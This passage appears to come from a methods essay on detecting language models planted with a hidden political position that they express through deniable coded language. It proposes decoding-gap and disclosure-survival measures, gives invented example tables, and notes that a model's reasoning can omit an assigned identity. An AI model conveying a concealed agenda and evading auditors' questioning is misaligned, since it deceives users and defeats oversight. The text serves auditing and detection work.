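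A replacement task can also identify the in-group before the experiment starts, which party labels do poorly. Brown University (2019) describes an experiment in which the sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer showed white Americans coded and openly racial statements, then asked about welfare. Compared with the control group, attitudes were most negative among self-described liberals with high racial resentment who had read the coded statement. Conservatives' support for welfare did not fall after either kind of statement. Researchers who used conservatives as the in-group and liberals as the outsiders would have looked for the effect in the wrong group.

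That experiment measured influence rather than understanding. A replacement task would miss covert dog whistles because readers don't notice them. To detect them, researchers would also have to measure readers' opinions after they read answers from either the planted model or the original.

Some messages concern the speaker, so the proposed experiment asks what the writer believes. *White by Another Name?*, a set of four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants, provides a precedent. In one experiment, White Christians read about a politician who was concerned about bias against Christians. Compared with a control, they thought this politician cared more about bias against White people and was more willing to fight for them. In two others, reading about anti-Christian bias led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. A test of a language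 model also needs to compare how two groups react to the same claim.

The groups can also change during the research. Boholm and colleagues studied three Swedish dog whistles on two internet forums, Flashback, which has a strong anti-immigrant subtext, and the more moderate Familjeliv. They found partial support for the idea that changes in coded use on Flashback come before similar changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. As a code spreads, fewer readers are outsiders, so researchers should check what their readers know shortly before the experiment.

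### Measuring the gap between audiences

Mendelsohn and colleagues attribute the power of dog whistles to the difference between what the in-group and outsiders understand. The experiment can measure this difference as a decoding gap, the percentage of in-group readers who correctly identify the planted position minus the percentage of outsiders who do. The figures in the table are invented.

| Model | In-group readers who name the position | Outsiders who name it | Gap |
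|---|---|---|---|
| Planted position, unstated | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Openly partisan model | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

In-group readers often find the position in the original model's answers too, perhaps because they expect to find it everywhere. Subtracting that model's gap leaves 30 points that the planted position can explain:

corrected gap = (in-group − outsiders, planted) − (in-group − outsiders, original).

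Researchers should report the percentage of each group that understands a model's coded position, as well as the gap between the groups. The uncorrected gap is 30 points whether 90% of the in-group and 60% of outsiders understand the position or only 35% and 5% do. In the first case, the position is poorly hidden from outsiders, and in the second, most of the in-group misses it.

A position can still be deniable after an outsider has guessed it. To measure this, another panel could read the answer and the model's explanation, and judge whether someone who doesn't hold the position could reasonably have written both. That judgment applies Camp's standard and is separate from whether the panel believes the denial or thinks the speaker deserves blame.

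### Measuring how long the position stays unstated

The other main measure is the proportion of conversations that still contain no disclosure after each follow-up question. If every question has the same chance *d* of producing a disclosure, the proportion after *t* questions is (1 − *d*)ᵗ. With a 20% chance per question, about 33% of conversations (0.8⁵) still contain no disclosure after five questions.

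The chance of disclosure may vary between conversations. The last column of the table shows a model that discloses its position immediately in a fifth of conversations and never in the rest.

| Follow-ups | No disclosure, if the risk is 20% each time | No disclosure, if a fifth disclose at once and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% |
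| 5 | 33% | 80% |

The two models look identical after one question, so a test with a single follow-up can't distinguish them. An auditor who kept asking would eventually expose the first model in almost any conversation, but would catch the second by starting new conversations. The test also needs many conversations, because with only 100, a result of 33% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

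This measure is misleading by itself. The original model has no planted position to disclose, so it would score 100%. A model that condemned its planted position at the first question and stuck to that answer would also score 100%. Researchers should also report the proportion of conversations in which every reply was a literal retreat. If the model had disavowed its position or refused to answer in 20 of the 33 conversations without disclosure, only the other 13 would count as successful defences. Even those would mean little unless the in-group had understood the original answers.

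### What could still go wrong

Using language models instead of human readers would make the experiment much cheaper but less trustworthy. Models made too many mistakes in the dog-whistle benchmarks to replace in-group readers, and they are poor substitutes for outsiders. A model that learned the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan" in training may find it in a speech even when told to read as an ordinary voter, while a person who has never heard that meaning can't.

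Human readers can be too suspicious. Someone who has just studied a glossary of coded terms may see a code in every mention of cities or banks. If they count these innocent phrases as evidence and update by Bayes' rule, each one will wrongly make them more confident. Readers' mistakes on the original model's answers show how often this happens on average, but not which of the planted model's phrases they have misread.

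Even when researchers have planted a position in a model, a particular phrase may not express it. A model with a planted view on immigration may write "law and order" because the question was about crime. Researchers could remove the position, ask the same question a few hundred times and see whether the phrase becomes less common. If it does, the position made the phrase more likely, though the model may have used the phrase by association rather than for its double meaning.

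The model's written reasoning can't settle whether a coded position is intentional, since Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model's reasoning could completely omit a party identity it had been assigned. An explicit plan to use a dog whistle would be good evidence of intent, but the absence of such a plan would prove little.

An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot can't remove a suspected position or check what the operator planted. The auditor can still test whether two groups of readers understand the chatbot's answers differently and how the chatbot responds to follow-up questions. A large difference between the groups' readings would be a reason to ask the operator for the system prompt and training data, which might show where the second meaning came from.
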